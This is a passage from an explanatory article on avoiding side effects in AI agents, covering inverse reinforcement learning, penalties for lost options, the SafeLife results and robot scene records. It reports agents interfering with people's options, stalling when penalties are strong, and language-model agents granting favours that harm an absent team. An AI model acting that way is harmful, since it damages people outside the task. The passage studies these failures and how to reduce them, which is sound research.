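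Banerjee and colleagues simulated a driver with this bias in a small driving game and tried to explain 100 of its trips using inverse reinforcement learning. They supplied the true reward and let the method add a bonus for driving on ice. Even the best fit was poor. The original driver crossed two patches about equally often, while the imitation mostly crossed one of them and sometimes failed to reach its destination. No bonus of this kind could reproduce the behaviour of a driver who hadn't thought about the ice.

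They then estimated the biases of 1,000 simulated drivers, with good results for ice and traffic cones but poor results for parked cars. The penalty for hitting a parked car is so large that drivers attend to parked cars whatever their bias, so their behaviour reveals little about that bias. In a more realistic simulator with recorded traffic from the company Waymo, 12 minutes of driving per agent was enough to recover three other biases.

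Banerjee and colleagues estimated biases only for simulated drivers, who followed the same model that the method assumes. They also assume that the reward is known, whereas a robot that learns from its owner has to work out both the reward and the oversights. The robot can't tell from a single broken vase whether the owner doesn't care about the vase or overlooked it. Seeing what the owner does when the vase stands in plain view in the doorway would help, because an owner who cares about it should then walk.

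### Training on more rewards

Adding rewards during training addresses the failure to represent what people care about. But it gives the agent a larger problem to solve, with six classes instead of three in the house, and requires more training. Someone also has to think beforehand of a task that involves the vase.

This does not fix the failure to value the vase. A robot with six classes still rushes if it is rewarded only for the dish. A fuller model may even make a badly chosen reward more dangerous, since the catastrophes that Marklund and colleagues describe come from agents that understand their environment well.

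### Penalties for lost options

A second remedy gives the agent a reason to avoid damage that nobody thought to list. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, start from the idea that a broken vase matters because someone may want to use it later. They therefore add a reward for being able to complete possible future tasks:

$$r_{\text{aux}}(s) = \beta\, D(s) \sum_i F(i)\, \mathbb{E}\big[\gamma^{N_i(s)}\big]$$

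Each future task $i$ is to reach a particular state, $F(i)$ is the task's probability, and $N_i(s)$ is the number of steps needed to reach that state from $s$. A task adds nothing if its state can't be reached from $s$. $D(s)$ is $1 - \gamma$ until the episode ends and 1 at the end, and $\beta$ sets the weight given to future tasks.

At the start, the agent can reach all eight states of the house. After walking and washing the dish, it can still reach four of them, while after rushing and washing the dish it can reach two. An older approach rewards the agent for being able to return to its starting state. That reward would not favor either route here, because the agent cannot return once it has washed the dish.

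With all eight future tasks equally likely, the robot walks to the kitchen and washes the dish when $\beta$ is between about 0.9 and 25. It rushes when $\beta$ is lower. When $\beta$ is higher, it never washes the dish, because leaving it dirty keeps more options open. Krakovna and colleagues choose the highest $\beta$ at which the agent still completes its task.

Valuing future tasks can lead an agent to interfere with other people. If someone is about to eat a piece of sushi, the agent has a reason to take it away, because eating it would make any future task that involves the sushi impossible. To prevent this, Krakovna and colleagues compare the agent's situation with what would have happened under a default policy, such as doing nothing, so the agent gets no credit for preserving options that would have disappeared anyway.

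They tested this in small grid worlds. The table shows how often agents interfered with the sushi and how many side effects they caused per episode:

| Extra reward | Sushi | Vase in the way | Box near a corner | Two boxes, two coins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Ability to return to the start | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Future tasks | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Future tasks, compared with a default | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
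| The same, with a neural network | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.53 |

The exact method ran out of memory with three boxes and three coins. The neural network could handle that case, but the agent using it still caused 1.04 side effects per episode, compared with 3 for an agent without the extra reward. The proof that the default removes the incentive to interfere covers only environments without randomness, and someone has to decide what counts as the default. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (2018), which introduced a closely related penalty, also does not claim to be a complete solution.

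Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, scaled up a similar idea. They subtract a penalty from the reward for each action:

$$\frac{\lambda}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \big|Q_i(s, a) - Q_i(s, \text{do nothing})\big|$$

Each $Q_i$ is the value of an action under an auxiliary reward unrelated to the task, so the penalty discourages actions that greatly change what the agent could achieve. In their main experiments, they used a single auxiliary reward, the output of an encoder that had learned to compress images of the environment. Their test was SafeLife, a game with billions of states in which agents can easily destroy fragile green patterns. Compared with the same learning algorithm without the penalty, the results were:

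| Task | Side effects | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Build patterns | 28% | Higher |
| Build patterns in a crowded world | 63% | Lower |
| Build patterns while new cells appear at random | 39% | 111% |
| Remove patterns | About 75% | Similar |

The method helps, but unevenly. When Turner and colleagues made the penalty too strong, the agent stopped moving. The method also doesn't prevent damage during training.

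Both approaches can protect only what the agent represents. To a robot that distinguishes only the three dish classes, rushing seems to close off no more options than walking, so the reward for future tasks can't protect the vase. Turner and colleagues avoid this problem by learning their encoder from images rather than from the task's reward. Penalties therefore help agents that represent the vase but give it no weight.

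*Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) reports that most work on side effects in language-model agents tests finished agents and doesn't change how they train. *The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026) is an exception, and looks for ways to reduce the harm. Its agents can grant one another favours, some of which are traps that would harm an absent team. A penalty for side effects cut the share of trap favours that did harm from 43.9% to 24.1%. It also cut the share of favours granted from 77.5% to 70.5%, so part of the improvement came from agents helping less. Automatic reports of errors caused by earlier changes seemed instead to let agents keep granting favours in safer ways.

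### Simplifying for each task and keeping the full record

Like people, a robot can also build a new abstraction for each task while keeping a fuller record of the world. *Scaling Trusted Autonomy* (Quartey, 2026), a dissertation on robots that follow spoken or written instructions, develops two systems along these lines. LIMP turns an instruction into explicit requirements and a map of the objects it involves, which the user can inspect before the robot moves. REALM adds a lasting three-dimensional record of the scene, which it updates after each task and then uses to build the next task's map.

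If the first instruction is to move a book and the second is to move a vase, the map for the first can leave out the vase without deleting it from the record. Keeping the record avoids the problem of the robot with three classes, which has nothing to go back to. It also reduces the need to guess future tasks, but a visual record may show where the vase is without showing who owns it or how much it matters to them.

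A drawback is that the robot has to store the record and keep it accurate, since its own actions can make its map out of date. The evidence is also early. Quartey demonstrates REALM on a garden scene with two successive instructions, which shows that the updating can work but not how errors build up over months in a busy house.

The robot has to check its plan against the full record before it acts, because keeping the vase in the record doesn't stop the robot from breaking it during the first task. REALM already predicts the physical effects of planned movements, so a designer could have it flag any change that the instruction didn't ask for. Someone would still have to decide which of those changes matter, since even a careful robot moves air, uses electricity and leaves marks on the floor.
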